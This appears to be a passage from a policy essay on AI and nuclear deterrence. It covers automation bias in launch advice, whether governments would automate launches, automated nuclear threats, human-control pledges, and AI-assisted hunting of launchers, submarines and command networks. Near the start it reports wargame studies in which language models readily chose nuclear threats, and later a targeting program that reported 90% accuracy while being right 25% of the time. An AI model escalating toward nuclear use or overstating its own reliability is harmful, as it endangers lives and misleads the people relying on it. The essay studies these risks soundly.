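These studies indicate that some models readily choose nuclear threats, and that the choice varies with the model, the task and the wording. They do not show that AI makes a human decision more dangerous. That would depend on how a model's advice differs from what human staff would have said, and on how far leaders follow the model.

Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios, which would help with the first part. For the second, researchers could run an experiment with officers and officials who have worked on nuclear policy. Each participant would read about a crisis, make a provisional choice, receive a written recommendation and then make a final choice. The researchers would randomly vary whether the recommendation was restrained or forceful, and whether they attributed it to an AI or to human staff.

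If forceful advice changed decisions equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human, the danger would be bad advice, which leaders could always get from people. If it changed decisions more under the AI label, that would be evidence of automation bias, an effect that human advisers do not have. Some recommendations should also contain a factual error that participants could find in their briefing papers, to test whether the AI label makes people check less.

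The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 10% of participants chose a nuclear option after restrained advice and 20% did after forceful advice, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Recruiting 400 experienced officials would be hard, and students might react differently. Even the officials would know the crisis was not real, but the experiment would at least measure the human decision that the current studies leave out.

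## Whether a government would let a machine order a launch

The models in Payne's games could order nuclear strikes because he cast them as heads of government. The military analyst Peter W. Singer thinks no real government is likely ever to give a machine that role. That claim is independent of his argument, in a June 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, that AI is making nuclear war more likely by changing how humans compete, judge their rivals and react under pressure.

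### Why Singer thinks leaders would refuse

Singer argues, mainly on political grounds, that leaders would not let AI start a nuclear war. The decision to use nuclear weapons could be the most important of a leader's life, and politicians rarely lack confidence in their own judgment. He argues that they would not even let AI choose a Supreme Court justice. Voters would probably object too. Singer reports that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders have even less reason to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch, and Xi Jinping holds that post.

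Singer also thinks armed forces want AI for other tasks. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, and AI helped them track and sort possible targets. Nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance, so they need constant, rapid analysis less. This is truer of cities and silos than of mobile missile launchers. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. That is useful evidence, but a military would be unlikely to advertise its most secret projects.

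Singer also mentions technical and legal obstacles. An enemy might manipulate the data a launch system relies on, and American law and an agreement with China both favour human control. But he accepts that the technology may improve and that governments may change or ignore laws, so he bases his prediction mainly on politics.

### How Singer thinks AI raises the risk

Singer's first worry is an arms race in which every government feels less secure. A state with far fewer nuclear weapons than its rival can still deter it, as China does with about 16% as many warheads as the United States. Singer thinks leaders would not tolerate such a gap in AI, because they fear that whoever gets ahead may stay ahead.

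Singer also expects AI to cause misjudgments. American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and shared them. Governments can count a rival's ships and missiles, but they cannot easily tell how good its military AI is. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union had far more bombers, and then far more missiles, than the United States, and Singer thinks similar mistakes about AI are likely.

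Singer's last worry is that hypersonic glide missiles that slip past sensors could cut decision time, which he estimates would fall from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. This is the least convincing of his three worries as a claim about AI. He says these missiles use AI-enabled guidance, but he doesn't show that they would be impossible, or much less dangerous, without it. A country with infrared satellites could also detect the launch even if its ground radars found the missile late.

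The fake images exist and the arms race is well under way, but no one has measured how much either raises the risk of nuclear war. Singer's positive claim is therefore partly a forecast too, although it is based on technology that governments already use.

### Whether reluctance is enough

Leaders probably don't want to hand a launch decision to a machine. But a leader who expects a surprise attack to kill everyone able to order retaliation might prefer automatic retaliation to none. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system because of that fear. In 2019, the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needed a similar system, partly because new weapons were leaving less time to respond.

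If decision times are shrinking, as Singer argues, this motive becomes stronger, which weakens his claim that no government will ever automate a launch. A president with only a few minutes to respond to hypersonic missiles would give up less deliberation by automating the decision and have more reason to fear dying before making it.

His prediction also covers every nuclear-armed government for an unlimited time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the nine had an independent 1% chance per decade of putting a machine in charge of a launch. The chance that at least one would do so within 50 years would be

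1 − 0.99^45 ≈ 36%.

Singer could therefore be right about almost every leader and still be wrong about the world.

The history partly supports him, however. The Soviet government had a strong motive to automate, but by most accounts it still left the last step to officers in a bunker. His prediction seems sound for the United States over the next few years, but much less so for all nine governments over several decades.

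### Why a leader might want to give up control

Singer assumes that losing control only hurts a leader, but the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that it can also help by making a nuclear threat easier to believe.

Suppose Russia invades a NATO country and threatens a nuclear attack if the alliance intervenes. NATO could retaliate, so carrying out the threat might destroy Russia. NATO's leaders know this and may decide that the Russian president is bluffing.

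Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz compare automating a nuclear launch to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must either swerve or crash. An automated launch system could work the same way, because the threat of retaliation does not deter a computer unless its programmers make it take retaliation into account. Leaders can also commit themselves by making public threats or giving launch authority to junior officers, but these methods still leave a person who can refuse at the last moment.

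The target's choice can be written as a simple inequality. Let *V* be the value to NATO of resisting, *L* the loss from a nuclear attack, and *p* the chance that resisting would lead to one. Then NATO should back down if

*p* × *L* > *V*.

With invented values of 10 for *V* and 100 for *L*, NATO should back down once *p* is above 10%. If its leaders think the chance is 5% when the Russian president decides and 15% when a machine does, automation turns a failed threat into a successful one. But automation also increases the risk to Russia. If NATO resists anyway, nuclear war is three times as likely, and a false alarm could start one even if NATO stays out.

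The strategy also fails if the rival doesn't believe the machine is on. NATO could not easily tell whether the software was running or whether the president had kept a secret off switch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could publicly test or announce the system, and they argue that even an uncertain claim could frighten a rival. A leader might therefore be tempted to bluff, claiming to have automated the launch while secretly keeping control. In that case, Singer would be right about delegation, but automated threats would still be a problem.

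### The experiment on British respondents

Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people respond to such a threat in three survey experiments, two with the British public and one with Members of Parliament (MPs). In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

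In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, a Russian AI system would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Respondents then estimated the chance of a Russian nuclear attack if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and said whether Britain should help cross it.

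| Sample | Estimated chance of nuclear use, automated threat compared with human threat | Support for crossing the red line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% for both) | About 9 percentage points lower |

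Each member of the public read one version, but there were too few MPs to divide into groups, so each MP read both in random order. The second and third experiments also left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because that sentence might have exaggerated the contrast.

In the first experiment, many respondents still supported crossing the red line when the threat was automated, with overall support between 42% and 47% in the two groups. Respondents who read about the automated system put the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher than the other group did. That fear might deter a government from building such a system, or it might make the threat more effective. The MPs did not think automation made accidents more likely.

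The MPs' answers only partly fit the theory that automated threats work because people find them more believable. Automation made the MPs less willing to resist, but they did not think an attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when the threat was automated, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either. The opening summary of *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), their article for general readers, describes automated threats as more credible, which fits the public's answers but not the MPs'.

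### What a survey can show about leaders

Results like these may also apply to leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments in which elites generally reacted the same way as the public. Public opinion can also affect policymakers directly. Smetana and Vranka ran an experiment with British parliamentarians and with British and American government employees. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), public support made these participants more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none.

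But an MP answering a questionnaire might not respond as a prime minister would in a crisis. A prime minister would have secret intelligence, military advice and worried allies, and would know that the missiles were real. The survey also told respondents that the automated system was on, so it did not test whether they could be persuaded of this, which might be the hardest part in a real crisis.

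Another gap is that the experiment measured how people respond when a rival automates, whereas Singer's prediction is about whether a leader would automate in the first place. The results show that automation might bring a benefit, but not that any leader would consider it worth the danger. Researchers could test the prediction more directly by asking officials how they would want their own country to retaliate, and varying the stated chance that they would die in the first strike.

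### What governments have promised

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment to some of the work that comes before a launch order. But the review states one administration's policy, and a later president can replace it.

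In Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Singer's AI Frontiers essay overstates the section's force by listing it among the laws and agreements that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions, since a statement of policy is weaker than a ban.

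In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on what the White House called "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the Chinese government's summary of the meeting made the same point. The statement did not set up inspections or define "human control".

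In Resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of whole NC3 systems, including any that use AI. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The nine were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS, a Singapore institute, points out that no nuclear-weapon state supported the resolution. China abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

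A government could vote against the resolution and still oppose letting a machine order a launch. Britain, France and the United States have all made some public commitment to human control. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and governments that rely on these weapons might oppose it for that reason alone. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote to a wider dislike of international rules on AI. The American delegation had complained that a related resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

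### The Shenzhen summit

In November 2026, a stronger agreement seemed possible. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that China, Russia and the United States were negotiating over controls on AI in the nuclear sphere. Their leaders were due to meet at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen.

Trump, Xi and Putin met on 19 November, but the published accounts of their joint declaration mention no agreement on AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They set out no steps for managing those risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds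 that they gave no timetable and that Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

Donald Trump and Xi reached a separate understanding about military AI, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's term. Bessent also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first phrase covers far more than the second, and he did not explain what counts as major.

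The understanding is also informal. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's official news agency did report that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

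The United States and China had made somewhat more concrete plans in September, when the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) argues that these are best seen as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other. They have no means of enforcement or verification.

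### Whether the pledges show a present danger

Some people take the pledges as evidence that governments already see AI control of nuclear weapons as a serious danger. The agreement between Biden and Xi was the first of its kind and followed months of American pressure on China to discuss nuclear arms. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called the agreement a big victory for Biden. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has made no similar promise, which is odd if a government gives up nothing by making one.

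Singer, by contrast, thinks the agreement was easy to reach because neither leader would have let AI decide on a launch anyway. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, similarly told reporters at the time that the agreement did not come from concern that either country was about to give AI control, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start.

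Sullivan's account is strong evidence for Singer's reading, because an official announcing an agreement usually has reason to exaggerate its importance. China's earlier resistance is weak evidence against it, because Beijing had long avoided nuclear talks of any kind and might have hesitated over even a harmless promise. Russia's silence is harder to interpret. Moscow often makes nuclear threats and might want to keep the option of automating one, but it might also simply dislike restrictions.

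The pledges are therefore poor evidence that governments are close to letting a machine order a launch. A promise not to do something that nobody planned changes little. But the promise could still matter in ten years, even if it prevented nothing in 2024, because it is easier to rule out a system before anyone has built it, while it has no budget and no contractors or commanders to defend it.

### What the promises leave open

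Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data and reports a 97% chance that an attack is under way. A second program suggests three possible responses, and the President picks one with four minutes left. The President's choice would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, because a human made the decision. It might even satisfy the 2022 posture review, if officers were watching the screens. But software would have shaped what the President believed and which responses the President considered.

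In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball argues that commanders under pressure may get lists of options that leave out more creative solutions. He considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. In *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*, Waslekar (2025) accepts that none of the five biggest nuclear powers says it uses AI to command a launch, but he calls this misleading because they use AI to detect threats and select targets.

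Singer thinks leaders would not follow a machine's advice against their own judgment, just as they would not let it decide for them. But a warning program can mislead a president without contradicting the president's judgment, because it supplies the information on which that judgment depends. Such software may also be closer to daily use than a machine that could order a launch. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command described AI as "now integral" to the command's mission. He was talking about analysing large streams of data, and it is unclear from the remark how much of that data concerns missile warning.

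The governments that promise human control may mean different things by it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, explain that some may understand it as a person "in the loop", who must approve an action, and others as a person "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. The American definition of NC3 is also broader than the Chinese one, which refers mainly to software for command and control, so the two governments could promise human control over different systems.

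More specific promises could close some of these gaps. Kimball suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants governments to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would give leaders more time to question a warning, whether or not AI had produced it. Governments could also promise that two sensors must detect an attack before anyone tells a president it is certain, and that no single program may process the data from both. Rivals would struggle to verify such a promise, because software is much easier to hide than a missile silo. But it would at least cover the warning, which the Biden–Xi statement leaves out.

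## Whether AI could expose or disable a retaliatory force

AI could weaken deterrence without playing any part in a launch decision. It could help an attacker locate hidden weapons or break into the networks that carry orders to them. A promise to keep humans in control would do little to reassure a government whose missiles a rival can find and destroy.

### The argument that hiding is getting harder

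In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was making nuclear weapons harder to protect. Their clearest evidence is that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017, according to their summary for the Belfer Center. If the failures were independent, two such warheads would destroy a silo 99% of the time, up from 17% in 1985. Lieber and Press attribute the increase to better missile guidance and more accurate measurement of the submarine's own position, not to AI.

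AI matters more for weapons that depend on hiding. For these weapons, Lieber and Press pointed to radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing. They listed AI among several technologies that add to the effect of better sensors and greater accuracy. They concluded that the United States should improve its ability to attack nuclear forces and not cut its own arsenal, because cuts leave an enemy with fewer targets to destroy.

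In *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that the article gave no technically valid reason to doubt that American missile submarines would survive. Lieber and Press's best historical example proves that a submarine force can be vulnerable, but it involved Soviet submarines, so it doesn't show that the American force is. At times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. But Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the podcast 80,000 Hours.

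### Finding and hitting a mobile launcher

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, track it, pass on its position and strike it. AI helps much more with some of these steps than with others.

Detection depends mainly on having enough satellites of the right kind. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land only about 30% of the time. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that satellite cameras could have seen all four at once less than 1% of the time.

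Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through clouds, but they used to be very expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large ones would cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years, and could produce detailed images of a given area only 20–40% of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each covers far less ground than a large one, but Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could monitor the Earth's surface continuously.

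AI helps most with identification. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers in public, so there are pictures to train a program on. But very few large vehicles are launchers. If there were a million other vehicles for each launcher, and a program mistook only 0.01% of them for launchers, it would produce about 100 false targets for every real one, the ratio that Fetter and Sankaran give. A second, independent check that caught 99% of these mistakes would leave one false target per launcher, which might be few enough to attack.

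But the owner of the launchers would try to defeat both checks. Crews can hide them under bridges and netting or send out decoys. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a launcher that looked like an ordinary truck. AI can also help crews avoid detection by generating fake radio signals that resemble a real missile unit's.

A program can also overstate its own accuracy. In a test that became public in 2021, the US Air Force trained a target-recognition program on data from one angle and then tried it on data from another. The program was right 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so the 25% figure is a poor guide to current programs. But an enemy can still save its best tricks for a war, so that no program can be trained on them beforehand.

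After identifying a launcher, the attacker has to follow it through tunnels, forests and traffic. Drones could do this, and Horowitz lists them among the reasons for concern in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. But an attacker cannot fly drones over a major rival's territory in peacetime, and in a war the rival would try to shoot them down.

The last two steps are a race against time. Horowitz points out that launchers keep moving while the attacker passes on their position and the weapon flies. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. In 20 minutes, a launcher driving at 40 km/h could get anywhere within an area of

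π × (40 × 20/60)² ≈ 560 square kilometres.

If the launcher had to stay on one road, it could be anywhere along a stretch of about 27 kilometres. AI can shorten the data processing before launch but not the flight. If processing took ten minutes, the launcher would have 30 minutes to move and could be anywhere within an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. An AI system that did the same work in one minute would cut this area to about 620 square kilometres. Even faster processing could not reduce it below about 560.

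An attacker could try to cover the whole area with nuclear warheads. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads for each launcher on a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher could choose between roads or leave them. At the higher rate, attacking a force of 100 launchers could require thousands of warheads.

The alternative is to correct the missile's aim in flight. The United States has avoided fitting its nuclear missiles with receivers for in-flight updates, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Its ballistic warheads also cannot steer after they separate from the missile, about ten minutes after launch. To hit moving launchers this way, the United States would need new missiles as well as new software.

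Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker has to hit to destroy mobile missile launchers, potentially by orders of magnitude. For example, a program might learn where the launchers' crews usually drive and hide. But the crews have simple ways to respond. If they drove twice as fast, the area would be four times as large, although they would also have more accidents with nuclear missiles on board.

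### Finding a submarine

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies mainly listen for submarines. AI could pick faint sounds out of the background noise and combine them with data from magnetic sensors and satellites. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean project collected ocean data and tried to train software to track submarines better than people can.

Some proposed methods of detecting submarines fail for physical reasons. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves that a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. But according to Fetter and Sankaran, a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable waves, so better software would not help the satellite find it.

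Magnetic sensors have a different problem, which is range. Ordinary ones can detect a well-protected submarine from a few hundred metres away. The most sensitive laboratory sensors might manage a few kilometres if engineers could make them work at sea. Suppose they succeeded and reached 5 kilometres. A drone aircraft flying at 120 km/h would search a strip 10 kilometres wide, or 28,800 square kilometres a day. American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and still reach targets in Russia, so scanning that whole area once a day would take

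300,000,000 ÷ 28,800 ≈ 10,400 aircraft,

all flying constantly. Underwater drones move at about a tenth of the speed, so the attacker would need ten times as many. Even then, a submarine travelling at 5 knots could be more than 200 kilometres away by the next pass.

AI could reduce these numbers by working out where to search, but it would need some evidence to work from, and the best place to collect it is a narrow passage. British and Chinese submarines have to go through known passages, which makes them easier to find than American submarines. Horowitz thinks that even there, deploying enough sensors would require advances in batteries and small electronics as well as in AI.

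Tracking a submarine once it had been found would also be hard. An underwater drone would need a nuclear reactor to match a submarine's speed and endurance, and it would have trouble reporting its position through water. The submarine's owner could release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys or play submarine recordings underwater. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

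### How certain an attacker has to be

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined him on the podcast, mainly stress that an attacker would need to be nearly certain of success. A state trying to disarm a major nuclear power would have to destroy submarines, launchers and silos at almost the same time, without having practised on the real targets. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

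The arithmetic supports them. Suppose an attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher, and that one result does not affect another:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance of destroying all 100 | Chance of destroying all, if there are only 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 12% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

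If each of the five steps worked 99% of the time, an attacker would destroy a given launcher about 95% of the time. That success rate would be extraordinary, but it would almost certainly leave a force of 100 launchers able to retaliate. If AI then made identification perfect, the rate would rise to 96%, and the chance of destroying all 100 launchers would rise only from 0.7% to 1.8%.

The last column supports Lieber and Press. A country with 20 launchers is far more exposed than one with 100, so the same improvement in AI could matter a great deal to North Korea but little to Russia. The column also illustrates their warning that cutting an arsenal can make it easier to destroy.

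The assumption of independence is doubtful, especially if one AI program identifies every target. Suppose there were a 95% chance that the program worked perfectly and a 5% chance that the enemy had found a way to fool it completely. The average number of survivors would still be five, but the attacker would have a 95% chance of destroying everything and a 5% chance of facing the entire force. A reckless leader might accept those odds, but a cautious one would question the 5% estimate, since nobody could have tested the program against the enemy's wartime tricks.

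Scholars and American policymakers have also long disagreed about whether an attacker needs to destroy the entire retaliatory force. Winter-Levy explains that most deterrence scholars think a partly successful strike is pointless, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

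Near-certainty also matters less to a leader who thinks war is coming anyway. Suppose a leader believes there is a probability *q* that a rival will soon fire all its missiles. Striking first would destroy a share *k* of them, but the rest would certainly be fired back. A first strike then reduces the expected number of incoming missiles whenever

*q* > 1 − *k*.

If *k* is 50%, the leader would have to think an attack more likely than not, but if *k* is 95%, a 5% chance would be enough. Real leaders would probably require a higher probability, because the first few warheads to hit their cities would matter far more than the ninetieth. Still, the calculation suggests that AI could make a crisis more dangerous long before it made a disarming strike reliable. The rival can make the same calculation and may decide to fire early.

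### Evidence from the wars with Iran

For decades, analysts relied largely on the failed hunt for Iraqi launchers in 1991 to judge whether mobile missiles could survive. The wars with Iran offer newer evidence. In the 12-day war of June 2025, Israel eliminated about half of Iran's estimated 400 mobile launchers, according to a *Foreign Affairs* essay summarised in Hvylya's *Foreign Affairs details how Iran's missile launches handed Israel a strategic advantage*.

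In 2026 the United States and Israel bombed Iran for more than five weeks. AI helped American forces sort possible targets, as Singer noted, but nobody has published how much it helped them find missile launchers. In early April, about half of Iran's launchers were still intact, according to American intelligence assessments that Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues described in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Ynetnews' *US intelligence* reported that Israeli officials thought only about 25% were still operational, but that estimate left out launchers buried underground.

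That difference in counting matters for nuclear deterrence. A launcher trapped behind a collapsed tunnel entrance cannot fire today, so a commander fighting a conventional war may reasonably treat it as destroyed. But if its crew can dig it out in two weeks, a nuclear-armed state could still use it to retaliate. Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence* reported an assessment that Iran could repair or recover many of its damaged and buried launchers. By May, Iran had regained access to most of its missile sites, launchers and underground facilities, according to classified assessments described in Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026).

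The attackers also struggled to tell what they had destroyed. After nearly a month, American intelligence could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles and drones, and the fate of another third was unclear, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence Assesses Only One-Third of Iran’s Missile Arsenal Confirmed Destroyed* (2026). In May, The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* (2026) reported an American estimate that Iran still had about 70% of its prewar missile stock. In November, Lior Ben Ari (2026) of Ynet relayed an American estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half the prewar stock, but this is weaker evidence of what survived the bombing because an Israeli source also said that Iran was rearming.

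All these figures come from officials, most of them anonymous, and some had reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage. But even the highest Israeli estimate falls far short of what a disarming strike would require, because a nuclear power that lost three-quarters of its 100 launchers would still have 25.

In several ways, the attackers had an easier task in Iran than they would in Russia or China. They had weeks, while a strike on a nuclear power would have to succeed within minutes or hours. They could bomb the same site repeatedly. Iran also kept firing missiles, and a launch can reveal the launcher's position. China is much larger than Iran, could attack satellites, and has thousands of underground facilities, according to a report quoted by The Washington Times (2026).

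But the comparison could also understate the danger to a nuclear power's launchers. The United States and Israel used conventional bombs, and a nuclear warhead destroys launchers over a much wider area. Iran had also prepared for this war. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*, it had dispersed its launchers and kept moving them between sites. A nuclear power attacked by surprise in peacetime might have many of its launchers parked at known bases.

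CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* draws the more worrying conclusion from recent attacks on strategic forces. It argues that China's forces still depend heavily on mobile launchers and are significantly less survivable than policymakers might expect. This is compatible with the evidence from Iran, because a force can be more vulnerable than its owner believed and still be able to retaliate. But a government that has just watched another country lose half its launchers may act before its own are attacked.

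### Attacking the command network

An attacker that could not find every missile might try to stop the launch order from reaching the missiles. AI systems now find serious flaws in widely used software, and nuclear systems have had flaws too. In the 1990s, according to Fetter and Sankaran, the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door through which intruders could have sent launch orders to its missile submarines. It has since found weaknesses in the submarines and land-based missiles it is developing to replace the current ones.

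An attacker who has found a flaw still has to know that exploiting it will work. Winter-Levy points out that nobody can safely test malware on a rival's live nuclear network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a first strike. The attacker would have to practise on a copy, which could only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. AI could try thousands of attacks on the copy, but it could not supply facts about the real network that nobody had stolen. The attacker would probably also have to keep its access for a long time, risking detection.

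The war in Ukraine provides some evidence of how well such attacks work. Just before its full-scale invasion in 2022, Russia disabled modems that connected Ukraine to the ViaSat satellite network, but Ukrainian forces still defended themselves effectively. More than 100 cyberattacks on satellite systems followed during the war, none as sophisticated. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that attacks like the one on ViaSat may work only once, when nobody expects them.

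However, an attacker may need to succeed only once, and only briefly. In 2007, Israeli hackers reportedly blinded Syria's air defences while Israeli aircraft bombed an unfinished nuclear reactor. The defences had to stay blinded only until the aircraft were home.

How much a delay matters depends on the weapon. If a cyberattack delayed the warning or the launch order for 20 of the roughly 25 minutes available for launch on warning, the incoming warheads could destroy the missiles in their silos, even if the network then recovered. A submarine commander could retaliate the next day, so a 20-minute delay would achieve almost nothing. Winter-Levy suggests that a delay might also give an attacker time to track down launchers and submarines. This is more plausible for launchers than for submarines, because searching the ocean could take far longer than any likely interruption.

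Some governments have prepared for the total loss of their command networks. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The commander opens the letter after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Some states also have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit by a large nuclear weapon.

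Fetter and Sankaran doubt that cyber weapons would do much to tempt a government into a first strike, because such weapons are so hard to test. But they think a government that had already decided to strike might add an unproven cyberattack to improve its odds. AI could make a first strike more tempting if it made attackers more confident that their cyberattacks would work, but defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws first, and it is unclear who will benefit more.

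Fear of a cyberattack may be more dangerous than the attack itself. If officers found an intruder in a nuclear network during a crisis, they might not be able to tell whether it was spying or preparing to shut the network down. A government that responded by delegating launch authority to field commanders would make accidental or unauthorised launches more likely.

### How much of the change is due to AI

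Silos would fairly clearly be vulnerable even without AI, because missiles are already accurate enough to destroy them. Accuracy may improve further for reasons that have little to do with AI. Fetter and Sankaran expect that within 10 to 20 years, quantum sensors could let missiles navigate far more precisely without satellites. A tenfold gain in accuracy would let an attacker destroy a silo with a warhead one-thousandth as powerful. By their estimate, an attack on the American silos might then kill 10,000 to 40,000 people instead of millions, which could make such an attack seem more thinkable.

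Mobile launchers are a harder case, because AI and satellites multiply each other's effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker's satellites can photograph 10% of the relevant roads in time and its analysts can examine 10% of those pictures, so that only 1% of the roads are examined. Enough new satellites to photograph every road would raise this to 10%, and so would AI that could examine every picture. Both together would raise it to 100%, so either could be said to have made the difference.

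*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise attributes the risk to a combination of sensors, AI and precise conventional weapons. The evidence for the separate parts is uneven:

| Capability | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Submarine-launched warheads that can destroy silos | Deployed |
| Small radar satellites | In commercial use; continuous coverage is a forecast |
| AI that finds targets in drone footage | Demonstrated in conventional war |
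| AI that detects preparations for a nuclear missile launch | Under research in the United States; results not public |
| Tracking all of a large power's launchers at once | Forecast |
| Searching the open ocean for missile submarines | Forecast |
| Cyberattacks that disrupt military communications | Demonstrated in conventional war |
| Cyberattacks that prevent nuclear retaliation | Forecast |

The forecasts depend on how fast both AI and other technologies advance. Horowitz accepts that the risk would grow if AI, batteries, communications and strike weapons all improved faster than most experts expected. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale argues that automated research might speed up these advances by making satellites and weapons cheaper.

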